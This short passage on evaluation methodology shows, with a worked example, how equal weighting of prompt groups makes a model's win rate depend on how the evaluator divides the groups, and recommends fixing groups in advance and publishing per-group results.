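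When every group has equal weight, the win rate depends on how the evaluator divides the prompts into groups rather than on how many prompts each group contains. If the evaluator splits chat into advice and small talk, and the model wins 40% on each, coding's weight falls from a half to a third and the win rate falls from 0.55 to 0.50. The evaluator should define the groups before seeing the results, and publish each group's win rate and number of comparisons so that readers with different needs can apply their own weights.
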